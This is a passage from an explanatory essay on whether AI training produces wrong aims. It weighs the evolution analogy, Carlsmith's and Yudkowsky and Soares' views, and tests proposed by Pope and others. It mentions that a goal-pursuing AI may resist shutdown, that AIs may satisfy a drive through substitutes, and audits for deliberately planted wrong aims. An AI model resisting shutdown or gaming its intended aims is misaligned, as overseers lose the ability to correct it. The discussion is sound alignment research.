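Hubinger and colleagues expect that some wrong aims will usually be simpler than the right one, because there are so many wrong aims. This was almost certainly true for humans, since hunger is much simpler to specify than a theory of genetics. The claim is much less clearly true for a model that has already learned human concepts from text.

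The strongest claim is that advanced AI *will* have the wrong aims, with disastrous results. In Carlsmith's summary, the book argues that current methods will produce AIs with strange drives, that the world these AIs would most want would be worthless to humans, and that superintelligent AIs could bring it about. Human evolution is evidence only for the claim about strange drives, and it is only a single case, without a designer. Besides the analogy, the book argues that some faults will be hard to find or repair and that others will appear only after AIs reflect on their aims or build new AIs, but these claims need evidence from AI.

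Carlsmith thinks strange drives are plausible but would not necessarily lead to disaster. An image classifier clearly behaves strangely on some inputs, and may mistake an altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus. But predicting a catastrophe also requires showing that an AI will behave strangely in the situations that matter, and in a catastrophic way. Carlsmith wants developers to build AIs that follow instructions safely, which doesn't require values good enough to be trusted with unlimited power. This is still difficult, because an AI that creatively pursues a long-term goal may have reasons to resist being shut down.

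Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that partly correct values would be enough. They expect that if an AI cared about kindness only as much as people care about genetic fitness, it would eventually find a substitute that satisfied the drive without helping anyone, just as contraception lets people have sex without reproducing.

### What would change each side's mind

Pessimists and optimists disagree mainly about how far inductive bias and developers' choices narrow the range of aims that training can produce. Pessimists think that many very different aims remain possible and that developers will miss important faults. Optimists expect a system's aims to stay close to what training rewarded, and think developers can find and correct many of the exceptions.

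Pope proposes testing part of this by applying an alignment technique together with a method that makes models more capable, then measuring whether the alignment technique becomes less effective. Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven capability advances, or 88 pairs, and expects no catastrophic interference in any pair. Frequent serious failures would be strong evidence against this view. Optimists should also become less confident if more capable models kept finding new substitutes for the intended aims, or if corrections worked only in situations like those in the new training data.

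Pessimists should become less confident if the intended aims carried over to very different situations across many training runs and several generations of models. The tests would have to distinguish the intended aim from plausible rivals, as disconnecting the lamp does. Pessimists should also become less confident if auditors reliably found wrong aims that another team had planted, without being told what to look for.

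Further evidence about human desires would probably change little about what we expect from trained AI. For example, birth rates might recover over many generations because people who want large families leave more descendants. That would show selection correcting human behaviour after conditions had changed, but not how a trained AI behaves before its developers correct it.
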